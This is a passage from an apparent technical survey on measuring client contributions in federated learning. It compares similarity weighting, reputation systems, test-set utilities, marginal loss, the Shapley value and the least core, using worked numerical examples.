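f(θ̃ᵢ) = α · (1 − exp(−exp(−α(θ̃ᵢ − 1))))

weightᵢ = nᵢ · exp(f(θ̃ᵢ)) / Σⱼ nⱼ · exp(f(θ̃ⱼ))

Wu and Wang found that α = 5 worked best. At that setting, angles below about 30 degrees all score nearly 5, while a right angle scores 0.28. The scores are used as exponents, so a record from a client at a right angle counts about a hundredth as much as one from a well-aligned client. In the two-parameter example, the angles for A, B and C are 16, 8 and 63 degrees, so in the first round FedAdp would give them weights of 66.2, 33.1 and 0.7 percent, where FedAvg gave 60, 30 and 10.

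FedAdp's proof bounds how much the loss falls in one round. The bound improves when clients whose updates align with the combined update get more weight, so FedAdp has a better guarantee than FedAvg. But the loss in the proof is an average over clients, weighted by dataset size. Errors on a class that only C holds barely affect this average, so the guarantee does not ensure that the model performs well on C's class.

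In the experiments, ten clients each held 600 images. Some had a random mix of classes, and the others had only one or two classes. After 15 rounds, the updates from one-class clients were nearly at right angles to the combined update. The table shows how many rounds, up to a limit of 300, each method needed to reach 95% accuracy on MNIST or 80% on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing).

| Dataset and clients | FedAvg | FedAdp |
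|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 mixed and 5 one-class | 133 | 61 |
| MNIST, 5 mixed and 5 two-class | 104 | 59 |
| MNIST, 3 mixed and 7 one-class | not reached (94.48%) | 187 |
| FashionMNIST, 5 mixed and 5 two-class | 196 | 107 |
| FashionMNIST, 3 mixed and 7 one-class | not reached (77.31%) | not reached (79.5%) |

These savings are large, but they come from federations where the mixed clients already held every class, so giving the one-class clients less weight lost no unique information.

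### Counting good and bad rounds

The Beta reputation system needs only a verdict of good or bad for each round. If a client has had a good rounds and b bad ones, its reputation is

r = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution over the client's chance of doing well, assuming every chance was equally likely at the start. A new client starts at 0.5, and a client with eight good rounds and two bad ones scores 9/12 = 0.75.

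The verdict can come from any measurement. Shi and colleagues describe a system that uses the loss, and *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning* (2023) uses the sign of the client's Shapley value. In *Hire When You Need to* (2023), a round is good if the client's model performs at least as well as the previous global model. A client that returns the global model unchanged always meets this condition, so its reputation approaches 1. Requiring a minimum improvement would prevent this, but it would also give some honest clients bad verdicts late in training, when improvements are small.

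Old rounds can hide a recent decline. Ten good rounds followed by five bad ones still give a score of 11/17 = 0.65. *Hire When You Need to* therefore multiplies each past verdict by a discount factor for every round since. With a factor of 0.8, the good rounds count as 1.46 and the bad ones as 3.36, so the same formula gives 0.36. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) instead makes a fall in reputation count for more than an equal rise.

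A reputation of 0.5 can belong to a newcomer or to a client with twenty good and twenty bad rounds. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) distinguishes them with an uncertainty value, 1 / (good rounds + bad rounds + 2), which is 0.5 for the newcomer and about 0.02 for the other client. The system also keeps a separate reputation for each field, so good work on images doesn't raise a client's reputation on text.

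*FLARE* (2025) uses reputations to weight clients rather than to admit or exclude them, so a suspect client still has some influence. Its clients also clip their updates and add random noise, which protects their data from a server that tries to infer it but makes any score computed from those updates less precise.

### Reputations shared between task publishers

A client may work for several task publishers, organisations that each recruit clients to train a model. A publisher that is new to a client can ask the others about it. Shi and colleagues describe schemes in which each publisher combines a direct reputation, based on its own dealings with the client, with indirect reputations from other publishers. The publishers store their opinions on a blockchain.

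Several of these schemes use subjective logic, in which an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. A publisher that has seen a client only twice can report mostly uncertainty. *A Survey on Participant Selection for Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (2022) describes a version that gives the opinions different weights. According to *Blockchain-empowered Federated Learning* (2024), smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) can also calculate the reputations automatically.

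The blockchain protects an opinion once a publisher has recorded it, but the opinion can still be false or based on a poor measurement. One scheme that Shi and colleagues cover uses a client's computing time to estimate how much of its data it used, so a client can cheat by computing slowly. Another requires the publisher to keep every local model from every round, which takes a lot of storage. A shared record also doesn't help with a client that is new to all the publishers.

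### When the unusual update is the valuable one

Similarity methods assume that a client whose update resembles the others contributes more. Shi and colleagues argue that this fails when clients hold different classes, because dissimilar updates can then carry knowledge the others lack. The assumption also gives clients a reason to imitate the global update, which the ACE attack exploits (see the section on dishonest clients). Shapley values computed from cosine similarity, covered with the other Shapley estimates, rest on the same assumption.

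Similarity can also fail when most clients have the same narrow data. In *FedImp*, Tran, Ta and Tran (2026) reran FedAdp with three clients that had balanced data and seven that all held the same few classes. The seven dominated the combined update, so their own updates looked well aligned with it, and FedAdp's accuracy dropped sharply.

Their alternative, FedImp, ignores the updates and scores the variety of a client's labels by their entropy:

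Sᵢ = −Σⱼ pⱼ · log_C(pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the client's records in class j and C is the number of classes. The score is 0 for a client whose records all belong to one class and 1 for a client with equal numbers of records in every class. The aggregation weight is proportional to nᵢ · exp(Sᵢ / τ), where τ is a setting fixed at 0.7 in the experiments.

Tran and colleagues tested FedImp on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, with three balanced clients and seven that held only digits. A small convolutional network reached 83% accuracy in 115 rounds with FedImp and 201 with FedAdp, though its accuracy with FedAdp later fell to about 82%. It never reached 83% with FedAvg.

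FedImp solves the problem of a narrow majority but makes things worse for C. Suppose there are ten classes, C holds only one of them, and A and B each hold the other nine in equal numbers. A and B score 0.95 and C scores 0, so C's weight falls from 10 percent under FedAvg to less than 3 percent. Tran and colleagues warn of this case and recommend against a small τ when low-entropy clients hold classes that others lack. They did not test the case, since their balanced clients held every class. FedImp also depends on label counts that only the client can make, so it has the weaknesses of self-reported information.

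*VARS-FL* (2026) selects clients for networks of connected devices with uneven data. A client's reputation is the average of its last five quality scores multiplied by log(1 + p), where p is the number of rounds it has taken part in. This favours regular participants, so a client with an average of 0.6 over 20 rounds (reputation 1.83) outranks one with an average of 0.9 over three rounds (1.25). The server therefore fills only part of each round by reputation and picks the remaining clients at random, which lets low-scoring clients like C train sometimes. But random picks don't improve C's score, and if the server also pays by reputation, C remains underpaid.

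## Utility games: comparing the model with and without a client

Scoring each client by itself usually underrates a client whose data are useful mainly in combination with other clients' data. A utility game instead scores clients by how much they change a group's result. The server should first define the utility v(S) of each group S, since every sharing rule, including the Shapley value, calculates scores only from these utilities.

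### Measuring utility on a test set

As Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach note in *Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023), most schemes use the accuracy of the coalition's model on held-out data. An untrained model already gets some answers right, for example 10% by guessing among ten equally common classes. The server has to subtract this baseline, or the first client to join earns ten points for what guessing would achieve. For tasks that predict a quantity, such as a price, the usual equivalent is

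R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always answers with the average.

Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips between wrong and right. On a test set of 200 records, one flip is worth half a point, so the 2 points the federation loses without B would amount to four records. Loss is more sensitive because it also reflects the model's confidence. Suppose that in a two-class task an update raises the probability the model gives to a correct label from 0.2 to 0.45. The prediction is still wrong, so accuracy stays the same, but the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 1.61 to 0.80. This makes loss (with its sign reversed, so that higher is better) a good choice for scoring single rounds, where accuracy may barely move. However,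 loss has no upper limit. One record whose correct label gets a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total, about as much as 13 records whose correct labels get a probability of 0.5.

Both measures give common classes most of the weight. Chen and colleagues recommend the macro F1 score when classes are extremely unbalanced. The F1 score of one class is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

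and macro F1 is the plain average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Take a test set with 950 common records and 50 rare ones. Without C, the model labels everything as common. With C, it finds 40 of the rare records and raises no false alarms. Accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, so C is worth 4 points. Macro F1 rises from 0.49 to 0.94, so C is worth 45.

Changing the metric can even partly reverse a ranking. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) scored the records of eight public datasets with accuracy and again with F1, then compared the two orders using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For Shapley values, the correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset, −0.19 on the passengers of the Titanic and −0.47 on a credit dataset. These scores are for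 single records. Client rankings may be steadier because each client pools many records, but two reasonable metrics could still disagree.

### Who chooses the test set

The scores also depend on the mix of classes in the test set. Suppose C's only effect is to teach the model a class that it then recognises 80% of the time. C adds 16 points of accuracy if a fifth of the test records belong to that class, 8 points if a tenth do, and nothing if none do. Clients can work this out, which is one reason why data providers find it hard to agree on a validation set, according to Xu, Wu and colleagues in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*. To make its payments defensible in a dispute, a server should match the mix to the model's intended use and publish it before anyone sees a score.

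Noise in the validation records also affects the scores. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the features of validation records, as an operator might to protect them. The Shapley values of the training records shrank towards zero, and fewer were positive. The experiments used a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a record by the training records closest to it. Moving a validation record slightly can change which training records are closest, and so which ones get the credit. Shen and colleagues adjust the noisy scores so that their spread and share of positive values match those of scores from clean records. A server that has the clean records could score on them directly, so the correction helps mainly when different parties hold the noisy and clean versions.

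*Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* replaces the validation set with cross-validation error, measured by training on part of the data and testing on the rest. In a federation, this would mean testing on the clients' own data, so a class that only a small client holds would have little effect on the scores.

### Measures that need no test set

A server without a test set can still define v(S), from the data or from the updates.

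| Measure | What raises it | What the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data quantity | More records | Truthful dataset sizes |
| Data volume | Records that differ widely in their features | A table of feature statistics from each client |
| Replication-resistant volume | The same variety, with little credit for copies | The clients' features in compressed form |
| Gradient similarity | An update that points the same way as everyone's combined update | Every client's separate update |
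| Information gain | Data that make the parameters more certain | A model that tracks its own uncertainty |

Data volume, which Xu, Wu and colleagues propose, starts from a matrix X with one row per record and one column per feature:

volume = √det(XᵀX)

With two records and two features, the volume is the area of the parallelogram that the records span. The records (1, 0) and (0, 1) have volume 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which are nearly identical, have volume 0.1. One advantage for federated learning is that the server can compute every coalition's volume from one table per client, because a coalition's table XᵀX is the sum of its members' tables. But these tables can expose individuals when a client holds few records, a risk that Chen and colleagues raise about statistics in general.

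There is only modest evidence that datasets with larger volume are more useful. Xu, Wu and colleagues drew pairs of random datasets of equal size and checked how often the one with the larger volume was better for linear regression. It gave a more accurate version of a key matrix in the solution in over 80% of trials. For prediction error, they report only that it won more than half the time, with up to ten features, where chance alone would give half. Volume also ignores labels, so a client with every label wrong keeps its full score, though Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage when labels are noisy. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of data valuation methods, notes that ignoring labels is often the main reason volume does poorly in practice.

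A client can also inflate its volume by copying records. If there are d features, duplicating the whole dataset multiplies its volume by 2^(d/2), which is 32 for ten features. The replication-resistant version divides the feature space into small cubes and replaces the records in each occupied cube with their average. It computes the volume of these averages and multiplies it by one factor per cube:

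ρ = 1 + α + α² + … + α^φ

Here φ is the number of records in the cube and α is a setting below 1. With α = 0.1, one record gives a factor of 1.1 and a million copies of it give 1.11. Xu and colleagues show how to set α so that copying cannot raise the total by more than about 10 percent. Wider cubes catch near-copies better but also merge records that are different.

Gradient similarity uses the clients' updates instead of their data. In *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues define v(S) as the cosine similarity between the combined update of coalition S and that of all clients. In the two-parameter example from the section on individual evaluation, C's own update had the lowest similarity, 0.45. Leaving out A lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.88, leaving out C lowers it to 0.97, and leaving out B lowers it to 0.999. C therefore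 ranks above B when clients are scored by leaving them out, even though the updates and the similarity measure are the same.

The measure gives lower scores to clients with bad labels. In a test with five clients that each held 600 images of digits, Xu, Lyu and colleagues corrupted 20, 40 and 60 percent of the labels of three clients, respectively. Those three had average similarities of 0.19, 0.09 and 0.04, while the two clean clients had 0.33 and 0.34. But noisy training can give an honest client a negative score. The measure also compares each client's update with the clients' combined update, so it works only while most of the combined update is sound.

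Information gain is the drop in uncertainty about the model's parameters after it is trained on a coalition's data. Suppose the model has one parameter, and both its initial uncertainty and the noise in each record have a variance of 1. After n records the variance is 1/(1 + n), and the gain is ½ · log₂(1 + n) bits. The first three records give one bit, and the next twelve give one more, so the measure has diminishing returns. It needs a Bayesian model, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters, and clients must agree on the training settings. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) describes how Sim and colleagues combined information gain with the Shapley value to decide how good a model each party receives.

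Chen and colleagues expect information gain to be robust to a few malicious clients, since poisoned data may increase the uncertainty. That depends on the model. In the one-number example, the variance falls with every record, whatever its value, so fifteen false records produce as much information gain as fifteen true ones.

*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) scores a client by the entropy of its update, roughly how many different directions the update spreads over. The score correlates with how well each client's model does alone, but C comes last by that standard. Chen and colleagues conclude that no existing measure reflects utility well for federations with complex data or a moderate number of malicious clients. The section on testing scores covers their experiments comparing the measures.

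### Scoring clients for reliability, resilience and fairness

A hospital may care less about one more point of accuracy than about a model that doesn't change its diagnosis when a scan is slightly blurred. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, keeps the sharing rule and replaces accuracy with one of three other utilities:

- Fairness is 1 minus the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the model gives them a certain prediction.
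- Reliability is the share of test records whose prediction stays the same when random noise is added.
- Resilience is the share of correctly classified records that stay correct when an attacker makes small changes designed to cause an error.

Pejo trained models on census records, small photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 clients and with even or uneven data. Training lasted ten rounds, but the scores excluded the first because the large change from an untrained model would have outweighed the changes in later rounds. Pejo converted the utilities into scores with two sharing rules, marginal loss and an approximation of the Shapley value.

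Under the Shapley approximation, the rank correlation between clients' accuracy scores and their other scores was within 0.1 of zero in 21 of 32 comparisons, and between −0.39 and 0.31 in all of them. Under marginal loss, in one setting with 20 clients holding uneven sets of photographs, accuracy and resilience scores correlated at −0.55, so the clients that helped accuracy most tended to weaken the model against attack. The correlation between reliability and resilience scores was mostly above 0.5. Pejo concludes that a reward based only on accuracy may penalise clients that keep the model trustworthy.

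Some of this independence is probably noise, since most of the scores varied a lot and random error pushes correlations towards zero. The three utilities also share a weakness, since a model that gives the same answer to every input scores a perfect 1 on all of them. On the photographs, reliability and resilience fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3 later, while accuracy rose. A free rider that returns the shared model unchanged slows this decline, so it would probably earn a positive reliability score for doing nothing. These utilities should therefore supplement accuracy, not replace it.

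Tamine and colleagues point out that, for a family of sharing rules that includes marginal loss and the Shapley value, a client's score under a weighted mix of utilities is the same weighted mix of its separate scores. If B scores 2 for accuracy and 10 for reliability, and the server weights them at 70 and 30 percent, B's combined score is 4.4. The server can change the weights later without retraining.

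### Three rules for sharing the result

Shi and colleagues list three sharing rules that federated learning has borrowed from the theory of profit sharing in teams. An equal split gives every client the same share of the full group's utility. Marginal gain gives a client the increase in utility when it joins. Marginal loss, also called leave-one-out, gives it the decrease when it leaves:

marginal lossᵢ = v(all clients) − v(all clients except i)

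Applied to the accuracy figures for A, B and C, the rules give these scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 80 |
| Marginal gain, joining in the order A, B, C | 60 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| Marginal gain, joining in the order B, A, C | 14 | 50 | 16 | 80 |
| Marginal loss | 10 | 2 | 16 | 28 |

The equal split requires only the final model's utility and leaves no room for dispute over how the shares are calculated. But it gives free riders a full share. If a fourth client joined with no data and the model's utility stayed the same, that client would get 20 of the 80 points.

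Marginal gains always add up to the group's utility, because each client's gain starts where the previous client's ended. But they depend on the order in which clients join, as B's scores of 4 and 50 show. This encourages clients to join early, and Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach argue that early members of a federation deserve more because they help get the model started. That makes sense for a network of hospitals that grows over several years. When all clients start in the same round, any order is arbitrary, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

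Marginal loss doesn't depend on the order in which clients join, since it treats every client as the last to join. In the example, it leaves 52 of the 80 points unassigned. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010), a theoretical study of staff who choose between companies, explains why. If each new member adds less to a larger team, payments equal to marginal loss never exceed the profit, and the owner can keep the rest. To hand out all 80 points, a server can rescale the scores to 28.6, 5.7 and 45.7.

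The total can also be too large. Suppose one client has only photographs of cats and another only photographs of dogs. Neither can train a model that tells cats from dogs, but together they reach 90% accuracy, 40 points above guessing. Removing either client lowers accuracy by 40 points, so the scores add up to 80. Rescaling fixes this case too, but it fails when some scores are negative and the total is close to zero.

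### How a useful client can score zero

B scores 2 points by marginal loss, although it reaches a utility of 50 on its own and adding it to C raises the utility from 20 to 70. Its score is low because A's data cover nearly everything B's data do, so if either client leaves, the other fills most of the gap. If both leave, the utility falls from 80 to 20, a loss of 60 points, but their scores add up to only 12.

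The effect is complete when two clients hold identical data. Suppose B is replaced by a client that holds an exact copy of A's records, and that the copy adds nothing to any coalition that already includes A. The full group then reaches 78 points, the same as A and C alone. Removing either A or its copy leaves this total unchanged, so both score 0, while C scores 18. A server that dropped every client with a score of zero would remove both and be left with C's 20 points. It should instead drop one client at a time and recompute the scores after each removal, because A's score rises from 0 to 58 once the copy is gone.

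Marginal loss is therefore a relative measure. According to Shi and colleagues, it depends on how much the other clients contribute and doesn't show the actual value of the client's data. It does measure exactly how much worse the model would be if this client alone withdrew. Other scores measure this less well. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (2026) compared participants' Shapley values with the effect of each one dropping out. The values singled out a participant whose data differed sharply from the rest, but were harder to interpret for the others.

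### Retraining without each client

The direct way to compute marginal loss is to train the model again without each client. Wang, Dang and Zhou (2019), in *Measure Contribution of Participants in Federated Learning*, did this with a twist. They compare the predictions of the two models instead of their accuracy:

influence of client k = (1/n) · Σⱼ |ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ without k|

Here ŷⱼ is the prediction for record j and n is the number of records. The comparison needs no correct labels, so it can use any inputs. But the absolute value removes the sign, so the measure shows how much a client changes the predictions, not whether it improves them. A client whose mislabelled data lower a prediction from a correct 0.9 to 0.4 gets the same credit as one that raises a prediction from 0.4 to a correct 0.9.

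Wang and colleagues define a client's influence as the sum of the effects of deleting each of its records separately, then approximate it by deleting all of them together. The two results can differ greatly. If every record has a near-copy in the client's dataset, deleting one barely changes the model, while deleting all of them may change it a great deal. Deleting them together is the better measure for payment, since clients join and leave as a whole.

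The test used a cervical cancer risk dataset split evenly among five clients. The model was a support vector machine, a classifier that trains quickly on small tables, so the five extra training runs took little time. The scores came from the same records the model trained on, and the test did not compare them with any other measure. It therefore shows that the calculation is possible but gives little evidence about whether the scores are right.

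Scoring takes much more computation and communication for neural networks. With c clients, training and scoring take c + 1 times as many rounds as training alone. A federation of ten clients that trains for 100 rounds normally completes 1,000 local training runs. Computing every marginal loss requires ten more trainings with nine clients each, which adds 9,000 local runs and their network traffic.

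### Leaving a client out of each round

Nishio, Shinkuma and Mandayam (2020), in *Estimation of Individual Device Contributions for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, avoid the extra training by reusing the updates from the main run. In every round the server does the following:

1. It combines all the clients' models as usual and measures the performance of the result.
2. For each client, it combines the models again without that client's and measures the performance of that version.
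3. It adds the difference to the client's running total.

At the end, the method divides each total by the sum of all totals. In the federation of ten clients, it takes 1,000 extra combinations and tests on the server, but no extra work or traffic for the clients. In an experiment with three clients, it needed 46 to 49 percent less computation than retraining.

In that experiment, two clients each held 350 images of the digits 0 to 6, and the third held 350 images of 7 to 9. The third client scored highest both with retraining and with the round-by-round method. This was the right result, since the model couldn't exceed 70% accuracy without that client's data. Scoring clients by dataset size ranked all three equally, and weighting size by the number of classes put the third client last.

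The shortcut did worse in other settings. Nishio and colleagues measured its error as the distance between its scores and those from retraining, averaged over different dataset sizes. When the second client held only the digits 2 to 6, the error was 1.80, against 2.50 for shares by dataset size. When the first two clients held the same seven digits, shares by dataset size came closer, with an error of 2.55 against the shortcut's 3.57. The worst cases involved a client with only 50 images. Retraining scored such a client near zero, but the client sometimes improved the model for a round, and the shortcut added up these temporary gains. Nishio and colleagues suggest excluding clients with so little data. That would avoid the problem, but it could also exclude a small client with a rare class, the kind of client marginal loss is good at finding.

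The two methods also measure different things. Under retraining, the model without C is never trained on C's data. In the round-by-round version, the model without C still starts from a shared model that C helped to train in earlier rounds, so it may already recognise C's class. The score adds up the utility lost when C misses each round individually, which can be much less than the utility lost if C never takes part.

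Anyone implementing the method must also decide how to compute the model without a client. Nishio and colleagues average the remaining clients' models, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* subtracts the client's weighted update from the new model. In the FedAvg example, the combined update moves one parameter by +0.07. Subtracting A's part leaves −0.05, while averaging only B and C gives −0.125. The choice matters for a free rider that returns the model unchanged. Subtracting its update of zero changes nothing, so it scores exactly 0. Averaging only the other clients makes their combined step larger, so the free rider's score can be negative or, if the larger step overshoots, positive.

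Under secure aggregation, only the client knows its own update, so the client has to subtract it from the shared model, test the result and report its own score. Marginal loss is then self-reported, and clients can lie about it as they can about other self-reported information.

Even so, the method is still used. In *Beyond Non-IID* (2026), one participant, the learner, wants a model for its own data, which may be quite different from the other clients'. Each round, the learner leaves out each client in turn and measures how much the loss rises on a small dataset of its own. It gives more weight to clients whose omission raises the loss, and an exponent controls how strongly it favours them. The scores don't add up to a meaningful total, but that matters less here because the learner uses them only to set weights, not to pay clients. Redundant clients are still a problem, since two clients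 with the same helpful data can both appear useless and lose their weight.

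## The Shapley value: averaging over every order of joining

Marginal gains depend on the order of joining, so in 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed calculating them for every possible order and averaging them. This average, the Shapley value, has become the most widely used rule in research on scoring clients.

### Two forms of the formula

Let c be the number of clients, so that they can join in c! different orders. For an order π, let Pᵢ(π) be the clients that join before client i. Its Shapley value is

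φᵢ = (1/c!) · Σ_π [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))]

The bracket is what client i adds to the clients already present. The sum runs over all orders, and dividing by c! turns it into an average. A, B and C can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 2 | 18 |
| B, A, C | 14 | 50 | 16 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 58 | 2 | 20 |
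| C, B, A | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 212 | 158 | 110 |
| Shapley value (total / 6) | 35.3 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

The three scores add up to 80, the utility of the full group.

Some orders repeat the same comparison. A joins an empty federation in the top two rows, for instance. Grouping the repeats gives a form with one term per coalition:

φᵢ = (1/c) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / M(|S|)

Here S runs over every coalition without client i, including the empty one, and M(|S|) is the number of these coalitions that are the same size as S. The formula averages client i's marginal contributions within each coalition size, then averages over the sizes. B adds 50 to the empty coalition, an average of 27 to a single client (4 to A, 50 to C), and 2 to A and C together. B's Shapley value is the average of 50, 27 and 2, which is 26.3.

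Marginal loss gave B only 2 points, but the Shapley value also counts the coalitions without A. If a client with an exact copy of A's records replaces B, the Shapley value gives A and the copy 29.7 points each, while marginal loss gave both zero.

### Four properties that leave one rule

The usual argument for this average is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the utility of the full group.
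- Symmetry: two clients that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a client that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the utility is the sum of two measures, each client's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

The proof splits the utility into pieces whose scores follow from the properties. A, B and C reach 60, 50 and 20 on their own. A and B together reach 64 instead of 60 + 50 = 110, so their pairing has a synergy of −46. Likewise, A and C have a synergy of −2, B and C have none, and the group of three has a further −2. The −46 can be treated as a game by itself, in which a coalition has utility −46 if it contains both A and B, and zero otherwise. C changes nothing in this game, so it gets zero. A and B are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, which must add up to −46, or −23 each. By additivity, A's score is the sum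 of its scores for all the pieces, 60 − 23 − 1 − 0.7 = 35.3.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the properties single out the Shapley value even if a rule has to satisfy them only for the game in question, the smaller games among some of its players, and the games obtained by adding and subtracting these. The rule doesn't have to satisfy them for every possible utility function, which is useful because a federation has only one.

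Efficiency suits a server that has a fixed budget to divide. If the server only ranks clients, the total doesn't matter, and Diehl and Wilson (2025) note in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that a model's performance doesn't directly correspond to a sum of money. Dropping efficiency gives the semivalues, which average marginal contributions with other weights. Marginal loss is one semivalue, and the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, is another. The Banzhaf value gives A 35.5, B 26.5 and C 18.5, a total of 80.5. It is often steadier than the Shapley value. When Tamine and colleagues switched from accuracy to F1, the Shapley rankings of records on the Titanic and credit datasets partly reversed, but the Banzhaf rankings under the two metrics had correlations of 0.94 and 0.87. The Banzhaf value did worse than the Shapley value on only one of their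 eight datasets.

Symmetry is easy to justify when all clients start together. But Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a client joining late with a duplicate of an early member's data gets the same score as that member. The score also doesn't reflect what the data cost to collect, unless the utility includes it. A client can also exploit the rule by registering twice (see the section on dishonest clients).

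The null player property should deal with free riders, and a payment rule without it would be hard to justify. In practice, training involves randomness, so a client with no data will usually get a small positive or negative score. A score of zero is also a weak deterrent if the free rider still receives the final model.

Additivity is the property least related to fairness, but it is convenient. *Evaluating client contribution in Federated learning*, a post from the German university FAU, explains how additivity lets a server split the final accuracy into the gains of each round, score the clients round by round and add up the scores. The sum is the exact Shapley value for the round-by-round utilities, but it can differ from the Shapley value under retraining, just as marginal loss measured round by round can differ from marginal loss measured by retraining.

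Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, doubt that additivity is needed. In machine learning, it is usually justified by saying that scores computed for single test records should add up to the score for the whole test set, but a server can define its utility on the whole test set from the start. Even without additivity, any efficient and symmetric rule that depends only on a client's own marginal contributions is still the Shapley value.

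### What a score of 35.3 means

A's score is its average contribution to this federation, under this utility and on this test set, rather than a fixed value of A's data. If B had never joined, A would score 59, the average of the 60 points it adds when it joins first and the 58 it adds when it joins after C. B's presence lowers A's score by 23.7 points, even though A's records are the same.

Scores also shrink as a federation grows. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, kept one dataset fixed while adding other owners drawn at random from a common population. They proved that the fixed owner's Shapley value approaches

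(nᵢ / n̄) · dᵢ · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(c−1)) / c

where nᵢ is its number of records, n̄ is the average number per owner, and dᵢ measures how far its data differ from everyone else's in a direction that the utility rewards. Going from 10 owners to 100 cuts the last factor from 0.28 to 0.05. A federation that pays a fixed price per point should therefore expect complaints from existing members whenever it expands. The result assumes that utility depends smoothly on the mix of the pooled data and not on the amount, and the approximation becomes accurate only slowly, so it is a poor substitute for exact scores in a federation of ten.

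Standalone utilities make up a large part of the scores in a small federation. With three clients, each client's accuracy on its own counts for a third of its average. This is why C ranks last, although removing C would lower the full model's accuracy by 16 points and removing A would lower it by only 10. But a model trained by one client is often one that nobody would deploy, so the server has to decide what utility to assign it. If the server treats single-client models as no better than untrained ones, the scores become 27 for A, 23 for B and 30 for C. C moves from last place to first, although the full model has not changed.

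Diehl and Wilson tested how this choice affects payouts to single records. For each dataset, they varied the minimum size at which a coalition counted as trained, up to a tenth of the data. For the median record in a credit dataset, the gap between its highest and lowest payout across these settings was about five times the average payout. One popular valuation package ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default, so a user may make this choice without knowing it. Marginal loss avoids the problem because it uses only the full group and the groups that lack one client. A server that pays by Shapley value should fix its treatment of small coalitions in advance and publish it, as it should with the test set.

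High scorers don't necessarily make a good team, either.

| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Utility of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 61.7 | 64 |
| A and C | 53.7 | 78 |
| B and C | 44.7 | 70 |

A server that kept the two top scorers would pick the weakest pair. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain why choosing training records this way can do no better than choosing at random. Three clients can form seven teams, and three scores cannot preserve all the information in seven utilities, so two games with different best teams can have identical Shapley values. The problem is worst when the test set covers several classes, because adding up the values keeps rewarding training records for a class that other records already cover. Tian and colleagues compute separate Shapley values for each validation record and combine them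 so that training records get less credit for helping with a validation record that others already cover well.

### The least core: paying groups enough to stay

The Shapley value assumes that everyone joins. According to Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach, that assumption is safe only if merging two separate groups never lowers their total utility. In this example, A and B reach 60 and 50 separately but only 64 together, so if the points were money, both would rather work alone.

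The core starts from this concern. It is the set of payments that give every coalition at least its own utility, so that no group gains by leaving. Often no such payments exist. The least core then makes the largest shortfall, e, as small as possible:

minimize e, subject to

- Σ φᵢ = v(all clients), summed over all clients
- Σ φᵢ + e ≥ v(S), summed over the members of S, for every coalition S

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. In the example, A could reach 60 alone, and B and C could reach 70 together. These add up to 130, but there are only 80 points to share, so the shortfalls of A and of the pair must total 50. The best the server can do is split them evenly, at 25 each, which gives A a score of 35 and leaves 45 for B and C. The other constraints allow B anything from 25 to 27, with C getting the remaining 18 to 20.

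The server needs another rule to choose within this range. Yan and Procaccia take the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is the most even one and gives 35, 25 and 20. With this tie-break, the least core has every property of the Shapley value except additivity. The nucleolus, another refinement, also minimizes the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on, which gives 35, 26 and 19.

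Both are close to the Shapley scores of 35.3, 26.3 and 18.3, but the rules guarantee different things. The Shapley value gives equal scores to individuals who contribute equally, even if a whole group ends up with less than it could earn elsewhere. The least core limits how much any group loses by staying, and *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) argues for it over the Shapley value on that basis when paying creators whose work feeds AI-generated content. Yan and Procaccia also note that in behavioural experiments the core predicts how people divide money in markets better than the Shapley value does.

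The argument is strongest when clients share the revenue from a model they sell. In most federations, every member also receives the shared model. If A leaves, it gives up a model worth 80 points for one worth 60, so a shortfall of 25 in its score need not give it a reason to leave. Siomos and Passerat-Palmbach also suggest interpreting e as the cost of breaking a participation contract, which organisations would normally have signed.

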